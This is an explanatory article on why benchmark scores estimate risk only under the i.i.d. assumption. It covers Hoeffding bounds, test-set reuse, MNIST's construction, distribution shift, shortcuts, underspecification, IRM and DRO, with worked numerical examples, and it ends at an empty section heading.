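# Empirical risk minimisation, the i.i.d. assumption and what benchmark scores show about deployed models

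## What a benchmark score estimates and what it assumes

In machine learning, a benchmark is a shared set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output. For example, it might take a picture of a handwritten digit and output a guess from 0 to 9. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, determines how the model tells a 4 from a 9. It adjusts the numbers inside the program, called parameters, until the outputs mostly match the labels, which are answers people have supplied for a set of examples. This is called supervised learning.

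Benchmarks began as an aid to funding decisions and have since become the dominant way of evaluating models, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Moritz Hardt remarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that company executives now recite scores to shareholders. A score is the share of items a model got right on a finite list, such as 9,800 out of 10,000. Statistics provides an argument for using that score to estimate how often the model will be right on other inputs, but the argument holds only under conditions that a given benchmark may not meet.

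### Risk, empirical risk and the i.i.d. assumption

The argument starts from a data distribution $D$, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of an input $x$ and a correct label $y$. For handwritten digits, $D$ covers how often people write each digit, how they shape it and how the scanner changes the look of the ink. Nobody can write $D$ out, so researchers have only samples from it.

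A loss function measures how bad a single answer is. Classification usually uses the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Other loss functions can fit a task better. When a program reads the amounts on bank cheques, a mistake in the cents matters less than a mistake in the thousands, so *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) also adds up the errors in dollars.

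The risk of a model $f$ is its expected loss on data from the distribution:

$$R_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{loss}(f(x),y)\big]$$

With the zero-one loss this is the probability that $f$ gets the next item wrong. It is the quantity that a prospective user cares about (provided that $D$ really describes the use), and nobody can compute it, because nobody has $D$. What people can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled examples:

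$$\hat R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}(f(x_i),y_i)$$

The error rate on a benchmark is an empirical risk, and the accuracy is one minus that.

Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, is the recipe behind most supervised training. Out of a family $\mathcal F$ of candidate models, it takes the one with the lowest average loss on the training sample:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\hat R_S(f)$$

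A simple program might separate pictures of 0s from pictures of 1s by their share of dark pixels, with the threshold as its only parameter. ERM means trying every threshold, counting the mistakes on the training pictures and keeping the threshold with the fewest. Training a neural network, which can have thousands to trillions of parameters, follows roughly the same procedure. But finding the parameters that make the fewest mistakes is computationally intractable in general, even for simple linear rules. The training algorithm therefore lowers a smoother loss in small steps, which gives a good result but not necessarily the best one.

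*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces ERM for pattern classification to the 1961 dissertation of Bill Highleyman, who worked at Bell Labs. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the theory of when ERM succeeds. They announced their first results in 1968 and published the full paper in 1971.

The i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption connects the two kinds of risk. Under this assumption, all examples, in training and in testing, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It is as if someone reached blindly into the same enormous bin of digit images for each training example, each test item and every input the model will ever process.

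### The held-out guarantee

A program that memorises its training pictures and their labels, and guesses on anything else, has zero training error but is useless on new pictures. Researchers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and score the finished model on those. Hardt and Recht trace what may be the first such split to around 1960. Highleyman and his colleague Louis Kamentsky had scanned 1,800 letters and digits from 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe, at Sandia Labs, obtained the data, trained his method on the characters from 40 writers, tested it on those from the other 10, and got roughly 60 per cent wrong. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, then got 41.7 per cent wrong on the same split, so the two results could be compared directly.

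Take a finished model $f$ and a held-out test set of $n$ items drawn i.i.d. from $D$. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if $f$ gets item $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Since $f$ does not depend on the test items, the $Z_i$ are independent, and each has expected value $R_D(f)$. The test error is their average, so its expected value is also $R_D(f)$, which makes it an unbiased estimate of the risk. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, state the key condition that the new samples must come from the same distribution.

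An unbiased estimate can still be far off on any one occasion. Hoeffding's inequality, a result of 1963 about averages of independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1, limits how often that happens. Applied to the $Z_i$, it gives

$$P\big(R_D(f)-\hat R_S(f)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

for a test error that is too low by $\varepsilon$ or more. The same limit applies to a test error that is too high. The probability of one or the other is at most the sum of the two:

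$$P\big(|R_D(f)-\hat R_S(f)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Now call the right-hand side $\delta$, the probability of a misleading test that one is willing to accept, and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 95 per cent confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(2/\delta)=\ln 40\approx 3.69$. With 10,000 test items, the fraction under the root is 3.69 divided by 20,000, or about 0.000184, and its square root is 0.0136. So the test error lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the risk, either way. A model with a 5 per cent test error has a risk between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, unless the test set happened to be one of the unlucky 5 in 100. (Hardt and Recht print the margin with $\ln(1/\delta)$, which covers an error in one direction only and would give 1.2 points.)

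The margin in this formula depends only on $n$. The number of parameters, the training method and the number of people whose handwriting $D$ describes do not affect it, so a one-parameter threshold and a network with a trillion parameters get the same 1.4 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, so 1,000 items give a margin of 4.3 points, and halving the 1.4 points takes 40,000 items.

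The margin is also conservative, because it has to hold for every possible error rate. The score varies less when errors are rare, and a common approximation accounts for this. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) uses $\nu\pm z\sqrt{\nu(1-\nu)/n}$ for an observed error rate $\nu$, with $z$ about 2 for 95 per cent confidence. For an error rate of 1 per cent on 10,000 items, this gives a margin of plus or minus 0.2 percentage points.

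### Why the training error needs a stronger argument

None of this applies to the training sample, because the derivation assumes a model that does not depend on the items, and ERM selects a model for doing well on them. Suppose 1,000 programs each guess yes or no at random on 100 questions. Each has a risk of 50 per cent, but the best will get about 66 questions right by luck, and ERM selects that one.

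The way out is a guarantee that covers every candidate at once. Say that the family $\mathcal F$ contains $N$ models, listed before anyone looks at the data. For each model separately, the probability that its empirical risk is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. It follows that

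$$P\big(\text{some } f\in\mathcal F \text{ is off by } \varepsilon \text{ or more}\big)\le 2N e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If no model in the family is off by more than $\varepsilon$, then neither is the selected one, however the algorithm selected it. This also explains why ERM works. Let $f^*$ be the best model in the family. The risk of $\hat f$ is at most its training error plus $\varepsilon$. Its training error is no higher than that of $f^*$, which is at most the risk of $f^*$ plus $\varepsilon$. So the risk of $\hat f$ is within $2\varepsilon$ of the risk of $f^*$. The margin $\varepsilon$ depends on $N$ only through its logarithm. With 10,000 training examples, it grows from 1.4 points for a single model to 3.0 points for a million candidates.

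Counting models fails when the family is infinite, as it is for the darkness threshold, which can take any value. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways the family can label the $n$ items of the sample. If one sorts $n$ pictures by darkness, a threshold can fall in only $n+1$ places, so the infinitely many thresholds produce only $n+1$ different labellings. Their measure of a family's richness, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing a plane, it is three. When the VC dimension is a finite number $d$, the number of labellings grows no faster than a polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$, so its logarithm grows roughly like $d\ln n$, and the margin shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. This holds for all the models in the family at once and for any distribution, as long as the examples are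 i.i.d.

For large networks, these bounds tend to be too loose to rule out any error rate. Hardt and Recht discuss Inception, a network with 1,649,402 parameters that researchers trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, the family has $2^{32\times 1{,}649{,}402}$ members, and the union bound gives a margin of about 19, or 1,900 percentage points, although an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

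An experiment that Hardt and Recht credit to Zhang and colleagues suggests that a cleverer count would not obviously help. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the training images with random ones and ran the same training. The training loss still went to zero, and the test error was 90 per cent, which is what guessing among ten classes gives. With the true labels, the network also fitted its training images perfectly, but its test error was between 11 and 14 per cent, depending on which common safeguards against over-fitting were used. A perfect training score therefore did not show whether the model would do better than guessing on new images. Hardt and Recht say it is still an open question what makes such networks succeed on new data. The held-out test does not depend on the answer, which is a good reason for its central place in practice.

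### When the conditions fail

The independence assumption lets us count the test set as $n$ separate pieces of evidence. Real items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or many digits written by one person. Yadav and Bottou traced the images in MNIST, the best-known benchmark of handwritten digits, back to the people who wrote them. Of the 10,000 images in its standard test set, 4,999 came from only 48 writers, about 104 images each. If one of those writers writes 7s oddly, a model will tend to get all of that person's 7s wrong.

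The loss of information is easy to work out. Suppose that $k$ writers supply $m$ items each, so that $n=km$, and that the errors on any two items by the same writer have correlation $\rho$. With $\sigma^2$ for the variance of a single item's error, the sum of one writer's errors has variance $m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$. Adding up the $k$ writers and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the test error:

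$$\text{Var}(\hat R_S)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The effective sample size is $n$ divided by the bracket. If $\rho$ is 0.05, a modest value chosen for illustration, the bracket for the 48 writers is $1+103\times0.05\approx6.2$, and the 4,999 images carry about as much information as 810 independent ones. The error bar on that half of the test should then be two and a half times as wide as the usual formula gives. If each writer's digits were either all right or all wrong, the effective sample size would be 48. This clustering makes the estimate less certain but does not bias it. In MNIST the harm is probably limited, since Yadav and Bottou note that these images are very clean and contribute little to the total error.

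Reusing the test set breaks a different step, which assumes that $f$ does not depend on the test items. Suppose a team scores 20 versions of a model on 10,000 items and reports the best result. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and make their errors independently, each score has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Although each score alone is an unbiased estimate, the highest is biased upwards and will average about 80.7 per cent.

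If the team chooses all its candidates before testing any of them, the union bound still limits the gap between test error and risk, with the number of candidates $k$ in place of $N$. The gap can be larger when each score guides the next version. In a construction by Hardt and Recht, a team generates $k$ classifiers that answer yes or no at random, scores each on the test set, discards those that do no better than chance, and takes the majority vote of the rest. The vote's test error falls below one half by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $n$ is the number of test items, although its risk is still exactly one half. For $k$ candidates fixed in advance, the gap would be at most on the order of $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. Once $k$ approaches $n$, the test error of a model chosen this way no longer gives a useful bound on its risk.

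Textbooks advise locking the test set away, but Hardt points out in his essay that machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a remedy in which analysts query the held-out data only through a differentially private algorithm, meaning one whose answers hardly change when any single item changes.

When a test set is reused, comparisons between models remain reliable for much longer than the models' individual scores. Yadav and Bottou give an example with 10,000 digits, in which classifier A gets 200 wrong and classifier B gets 170 wrong. A alone fails on 40 digits and B alone fails on 10. Because both classifiers are tested on the same digits, only those 50 help determine which is better, and we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that A is worse, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. After only 50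 experiments, however, the confidence interval for A's own error rate widens to 2 per cent plus or minus 0.5 percentage points, which includes B's rate of 1.7 per cent. These calculations describe the worst case, and researchers have measured less harm from reuse on real benchmarks.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the test score is likely to be from $R_D(f)$, the risk on the distribution $D$ that the test items came from. If the inputs in use follow another distribution $Q$, the inequality does not connect the test score with $R_Q(f)$. Suppose a digit reader has a risk of 2 per cent on $D$, and in use four fifths of its inputs come from $D$ and a fifth from a group of writers whom the benchmark left out. Its risk in use is $0.8\times2\%+0.2\times r$, where $r$ is its risk on the missing group. Since $r$ could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the total could be anything from 1.6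 to 21.6 per cent. Ten million more test items from $D$ would not narrow that range, but labelled data from the missing group could, as could some separate reason to think that $r$ is small.

Even a small change of task can make a simple extrapolation from a benchmark score inaccurate. Wagstaff assembled five-digit US postal codes from the digits of the collection behind MNIST, each code in a single writer's hand. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, had misread 2.07 per cent of single MNIST digits. If it misread each digit in a code independently at that rate, the share of codes with at least one mistake would be $1-(1-0.0207)^5$, or 9.9 per cent. The observed figure was 7.0 per cent, so the extrapolation was too pessimistic, which nobody could have known from the MNIST score. Wagstaff suspects that the figure was lower because postal codes contain relatively few 8s and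 9s and error rates differ from digit to digit. Mistakes concentrated in the codes of a few hard-to-read writers would also lower the figure.

### How MNIST got its matching test set

The history of the digits in these examples bears directly on the i.i.d. assumption. In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau wanted programs that could read handwritten census forms, and it asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for data to assess them. As Wagstaff recounts, NIST collected handwriting from thousands of the Bureau's field staff across the country. It also collected samples from 500 high-school students in Maryland, intended as a challenging test from a new population. Each writer's form had room for 130 digits.

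In the contest that followed, by NIST's account, 29 groups from North America and Europe received a database of separated characters for training and later a second one for the test. All but three sent in results, and they met in late May 1992 to discuss them. According to Wagstaff's summary of the contest report, *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*, by Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, the students' digits were significantly harder than the Census employees' digits across 46 classifiers from 26 organisations. As Thomas and colleagues retell it, systems with less than 1 per cent error on held-out digits from the Census employees did substantially worse on the official test. This did not contradict the held-out guarantee, which covered only further digits by Census employees, because the official test used students' digits.

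NIST had recruited a different group of writers, but it had also used different methods to cut the individual digits out of the two groups' forms. Some of the extra errors may therefore come from the processing rather than from teenage handwriting.

NIST's guide to the data recommended using the students' digits as the test set. In the early 1990s, Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges decided against this. Their web page, *The MNIST Database*, explains that sensible conclusions from a learning experiment require a result that does not depend on which part of the data is used for training and which for testing. Cohen and colleagues, who extended the benchmark to letters in *EMNIST* (2017), see some merit in a harder, unfamiliar test but question whether the two groups of writers are similar enough for it.

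So they mixed the two sources to make MNIST, the "modified" NIST dataset. They put the digits written by 250 students in a new training set and those written by the other 250 in a new test set, then added Census digits to bring each set to 60,000. No writer appears in both sets. Researchers use only 10,000 of the test digits, half from each source.

The i.i.d. assumption nearly held on the new benchmark, apart from the clustering by writer, because three people had arranged the data that way. Scores improved steadily. LeCun's list of results from February 1999 runs from 12.0 per cent error for a plain linear classifier down to 0.7 per cent, and the lowest error has since reached 0.13 per cent. Each figure estimates the risk on further digits from an even mix of Census employees and Maryland students, processed in the same way. NIST's original split had posed a different problem, which was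 how well a program trained on one population would do on another. Remixing the data removed that problem from the benchmark without solving it. The Census Bureau wanted to read forms filled in by the general public, not by either of these groups in particular.

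## Why minimising training error can fail when the data change

The mismatch between NIST's samples and the public's handwriting is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the distribution of a model's training or test data and that of the data it is later used on. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for this difference. Other results partly do, but they all require some information or assumption about how the two distributions are related.

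### Three kinds of shift

There are two ways to factor the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P(y\mid x)$ is how likely each label is for a given input. $P(y)$ is how common each label is, and $P(x\mid y)$ is how often each input occurs among examples with a given label. Researchers name the common kinds of shift after the part that changes, as in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021).

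In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The images look different, but a cartoon cat is still a cat. According to a theorem in Kellis's MIT lecture *Dataset Shift*, training on the old distribution can still reach the lowest possible error on the new one if data are unlimited and every input that can occur in use can also occur in training. But training sets are finite, and a restricted model fits best where its training data lie. Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$ and ERM with squared error fits a straight line to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is $y=x-\tfrac16$, which is never off by more than 0.17 in that range. At $x=2$ it predicts 1.83 instead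 of 4.

In label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. For example, flu becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms do not change. Suppose a program detects 80 per cent of flu cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other patients. If half the patients have flu, its error rate is 12.5 per cent, and 94 per cent of the patients it flags have flu. If only 2 per cent have flu, the error rate falls to 5.3 per cent, but the flags become less reliable, because three quarters of the flagged patients do not have flu.

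In concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ itself changes. The same fizzy drink is called "soda" in one part of the United States and "pop" in another, so a model that learned the word in one region will be wrong in the other. Kellis gives the example of diabetes, whose definition and diagnosis change over the years, so a label taken automatically from patient records may no longer mean the same thing.

Real shifts often combine more than one type. The NIST students' digits are closest to covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes but the probability of each label for a given image stays the same. However, the same stroke could be a 1 in one group's handwriting and a 7 in another's, so those probabilities could change too.

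Without some restriction on how the data can shift, no training method can guarantee accuracy on the new data. In the textbook's example, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight while the pictures stay the same. A model with 95 per cent accuracy would drop to 5 per cent, and no number of unlabelled pictures would reveal the change.

### How much of a held-out score carries over

Total variation distance is one measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

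$$\text{TV}(D,Q)=\sup_A\big|P_D(A)-P_Q(A)\big|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same pair of input and label. One possible event $A$ is that the model gets the item wrong. With the zero-one loss, the probability of that event is the risk, so

$$\big|R_D(f)-R_Q(f)\big|\le\text{TV}(D,Q)$$

The same holds for any loss between 0 and 1. The risk is then the average, over thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds $t$, and each of these probabilities differs between the two distributions by at most the total variation distance.

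If a model has 95 per cent accuracy on $D$ and the distance between $D$ and $Q$ is 0.3, its error on $Q$ is at most 5 plus 30 per cent, which guarantees an accuracy of only 65 per cent. For the earlier digit reader, with a fifth of its inputs from a group of writers missing from the benchmark, the distance is at most 0.2. The bound allows an error of up to 22 per cent, close to the 21.6 per cent calculated directly.

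Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that this distance cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, if someone collects 10,000 photographs from each of two sources, probably no photograph will appear in both collections, so the samples alone would suggest a distance of 1 even if the sources were identical. The distance also includes differences that no model under consideration could detect, because its definition covers every possible event.

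Ben-David and colleagues therefore count only the differences that matter to a given family of models $\mathcal F$. They had published a first version of the theory in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. For yes-or-no classifiers, their later bound is

$$R_Q(f)\le R_D(f)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal F\Delta\mathcal F}(D,Q)+\lambda$$

The risk $R_D(f)$ is what an ordinary held-out test estimates.

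The divergence $d_{\mathcal F\Delta\mathcal F}$ is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of models in the family, between how often the two models disagree on inputs from $D$ and how often they disagree on inputs from $Q$. It depends only on the inputs, so unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it. In practice, researchers train a classifier to tell inputs from $D$ and $Q$ apart, and take easy separation as a sign of a large divergence.

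Finally, $\lambda$ is the smallest sum $R_D(g)+R_Q(g)$ that any model $g$ in the family can achieve. It is small if one of these models does well on both distributions.

To prove the bound, let $g$ be that best joint model. On an item from $Q$, $f$ can be wrong only if $g$ is wrong or the two disagree, so $R_Q(f)\le R_Q(g)+P_Q(f\ne g)$. By the definition of the divergence, $P_Q(f\ne g)$ exceeds $P_D(f\ne g)$ by at most half of $d_{\mathcal F\Delta\mathcal F}$. On $D$, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $P_D(f\ne g)\le R_D(f)+R_D(g)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

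Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from $Q$, because it includes an error rate on $Q$. When the cat and dog labels are swapped, the pictures do not change, so the divergence is zero and the held-out error is still 5 per cent. But any model that is right about a picture before the swap is wrong about it afterwards. The two risks of every model therefore add up to 1, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound allows any error rate. Someone who had only unlabelled pictures from $Q$ and assumed that $\lambda$ was small would conclude that the model was safe to use. Ben-David and colleagues assume that $\lambda$ is small, which is often reasonable. When a spam filter is moved to a new user, for example, the old and new users mostly agree on what counts as spam.

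Estimating the divergence requires no labels, but even this can take a large number of samples. The full theorem adds a margin to the error bound to allow for estimating the divergence from samples. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and a family of VC dimension 10, which is tiny by the standards of neural networks, that margin is 57 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The margin alone therefore puts the bound above the 50 per cent error expected from guessing at random between two classes.

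Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, compared the theory with the behaviour of real networks. They used ERM to train about 12,000 image classifiers on three collections, each containing several kinds of data, such as digits rotated by different angles, and tested the classifiers on kinds left out of training. The bounds were loose, mainly because the divergence was large. A separate classifier could easily tell the old data from the new, which raises the bound whether or not the difference affects the answers. $\lambda$ was fairly small, because a single classifier using a network's internal features could handle both old and new data.

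A loose bound could still be useful if it ranked models in the right order. Vedantam and colleagues checked this with rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One version of the bound had a correlation of 0.496 with the error on new data. Without $\lambda$, which a user would not know, the correlation fell to 0.136. The error on held-out data similar to the training data had a correlation of 0.712 by itself, so adding the divergence made the ranking less accurate. This is encouraging for ordinary test scores, at least on these datasets, although networks with the same held-out accuracy still differed considerably on new data.

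### Why ERM can prefer a shortcut

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a thought experiment about photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably outside them.

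A small calculation shows why ERM would produce such a rule. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that a model has two features available. The core feature, the animal's shape as read by a rather unreliable detector, matches the label 85 per cent of the time, and the background matches it 95 per cent. The two features are independent given the label.

When shape and background indicate the same animal, the best answer is that animal. They indicate different animals in 18.5 per cent of the pictures. The background is right and the shape wrong in $0.95\times0.15$, or 14.25 per cent, of all pictures, while the reverse is true in $0.05\times0.85$, or 4.25 per cent. The best possible rule on this distribution therefore follows the background every time, ignores the shape, and errs on 5 per cent of pictures. With enough training data, ERM will find this rule, as expected from the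 theory.

Suppose that in deployment the background matches the label only 50 per cent of the time. The rule that ERM chose is then wrong on half the pictures, while a rule that followed the shape would still be wrong on only 15 per cent. Yet on a held-out set from the training distribution, the background rule scores about 95 per cent and the shape rule about 85 per cent. With 10,000 items, each score is within about 1.4 points of the rule's true accuracy on that distribution, so the ranking there is hardly in doubt. More test items from the same distribution would increase confidence in this ranking, even though it is wrong for deployment.

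The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.45, the drop in the background's match rate. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 50 per cent (5 plus 45), which is exactly the background rule's error in deployment. The domain-adaptation bound also holds, but it doesn't help in choosing between the rules. For a family with just these two rules, the rate at which they disagree rises from 18.5 per cent in training to 50 per cent in deployment, a gap of 31.5 points. $\lambda$ is 30 per cent, the sum of the shape rule's 15 per cent errors on the two distributions. The bound comes to 66.5 per cent for the background rule and 76.5 per cent for the shape rule, although the shape rule is far better in deployment. In general, the divergence and $\lambda$ are the same for every model in the family, so the bound ranks the models in the same order as the held-out test does.

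Researchers have built a version of MNIST with coloured digits, in which the relationship between colour and label changes between training and test. Colour agrees with the label for 90 per cent of images in one training set and 80 per cent in the other, but for only 10 per cent in the test set. A model that used only colour would therefore score 10 per cent on the test set, and *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that ERM scored 10.0 per cent.

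Shortcuts also arise unintentionally. The Dive into Deep Learning chapter describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and it would have stayed accurate on further samples collected in the same way.

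Benchmark data are usually shuffled, which Arjovsky and colleagues remark is "not something that Nature does for us". Shuffling can remove the evidence that would expose a shortcut. Their example is MNIST, which mixed NIST's separate groups of writers. Comparing the groups could have shown which patterns are stable and which vary, but mixing them discarded that information.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

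In the cow example, following the background gives a lower training error than following the shape. Often, though, two such rules have the same training error. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and its shape is always clear, a rule based on either feature gets everything right, and the training data give no reason to prefer one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with practically the same held-out performance. Which one it returns may depend on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the initial parameters.

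One of their examples comes from epidemiology. A standard epidemic model has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average duration of infection $T$. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/T$, and case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a 10-day infection gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a 2-day infection, so both fit the early data equally well. But in the model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30 per cent in the first case and less than 5 per cent in the second. More accurate counts from the same early weeks would barely help to tell them apart.

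To look for the same effect in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed. They trained them on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. On the standard test images, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. At that spread, a copy two standard deviations above the average would get about 24.5 per cent right, and a copy two below would get about 15 per cent. Accuracy on the standard test did not reliably show which copies would do better on the pixelated images.

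The evidence of underspecification is the spread in accuracy between the copies, since most of the fall from 76 to 20 per cent was common to all of them. The spread was small on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, where the average accuracy was 25.9 per cent with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. How much the seed matters seems to depend a good deal on the type of shift.

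The team found larger differences among models based on BERT, an early language model, that were trained to rate how similar two sentences are. It fine-tuned 5 pre-trained versions of BERT with 20 different seeds each. On the benchmark, every model's ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with people's ratings. To see whether the models associated professions with a gender, the team then had them compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. The correlation between these associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who chose among the models by their benchmark scores would leave the strength of that stereotype largely to chance.

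D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the shortcut lowers error on the training distribution. One of their examples is a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around spots they judged to be cancerous. The ink may carry information that the rest of the photograph does not, so a model that does not use it could score worse on the held-out test. Where a problem is underspecified, it may be possible to find a model that performs better under shift without lowering the held-out score, but picking it out requires a further test or constraint.

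### Training for something other than the average

Because ERM relies on any feature that lowers the average loss, researchers have proposed minimising other quantities. Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses training data from separate environments, such as photographs from different countries or measurements from different hospitals. It looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

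Suppose the cow and camel pictures came from two countries in equal numbers. The background matches the label 98 per cent of the time in one country and 92 per cent in the other, while the shape matches 85 per cent of the time in both. In the pooled data the background matches 95 per cent of the time, so ERM still chooses it. If a model estimates the probability of a cow from the background alone, the correct estimate for a green picture is 98 per cent in one country and 92 per cent in the other, so no single estimate is best in both. With shape alone, the correct estimate for a cow-shaped animal is 85 per cent in both countries.

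IRM turns this into a constraint. Let $\Phi$ be the part of the model that extracts features from the input, $w$ the final classifier that works on those features, and $R_e$ the risk in environment $e$. Then IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The same final classifier must be optimal in each environment separately. The loss must depend on the predicted probabilities, as squared error and logarithmic loss do. With the zero-one loss, following the background would be optimal in both countries, so the constraint would not exclude it.

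This problem contains a separate minimisation for each environment, which makes it very hard to solve directly. The practical version therefore replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\gamma\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a number that multiplies its output. If scaling the output slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the model is not optimal there, and the squared slope of the loss with respect to $w$ adds to the total. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight given to invariance relative to average loss.

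IRM needs training data divided into environments between which the shortcut varies. If the background matched 95 per cent of the time in both countries, nothing in the data would lead IRM to reject it. The core relation must also stay the same in deployment. Even then, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains, the main theorem covers only linear features and classifiers, with conditions on how diverse the training environments are and how the data arise. A model that stops using the background also does worse on the ordinary held-out test, where its accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent.

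Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average with the worst case. The developer specifies a set $\mathcal U$ of distributions that the model might meet, and training solves

$$\min_{f}\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}R_Q(f)$$

One can picture an adversary who picks, for each model, the distribution in $\mathcal U$ on which that model does worst. In one approach that Michel developed, the adversary is a second model, which learns to represent the most damaging distribution while the first model is trained to do well on it. This approach aims to protect groups that are present in the training data but rare, because a model trained by ERM can do badly on them with little effect on its average error.

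The rule DRO picks depends on the choice of $\mathcal U$. If $\mathcal U$ contains only the two countries, the background rule errs on at most 8 per cent of pictures and the shape rule on 15 per cent, so DRO picks the background rule, just as ERM does. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain technical conditions, a solution to the robust problem over a set of training environments is also a stationary point of some weighted average of their risks (a point where that average has zero slope). In the example, any mixture of the two countries has a background match between 92 and 98 per cent, so the background rule has the lower error under every weighting. If $\mathcal U$ also includes places where the match is 50 per cent, the background rule's worst-case error rises to 50 per cent, and DRO picks the shape rule.

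Limiting only the size of the shift does not help. Let $\mathcal U$ contain every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.3 from the training distribution. The adversary can then raise any model's error by 30 points by moving that much probability onto cases the model gets wrong. The worst-case error is 35 per cent for the background rule and 45 per cent for the shape rule, so the two rules are again in the same order as under ERM. The developer has to know something about which features are likely to change.

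Neither method has clearly outperformed ERM in practice. On the coloured digits, IRM scored 10.2 per cent, barely above ERM's 10.0. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) found that carefully tuned ERM performed at least as well on average as eight specialised alternatives.

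## How supervised models performed on new data

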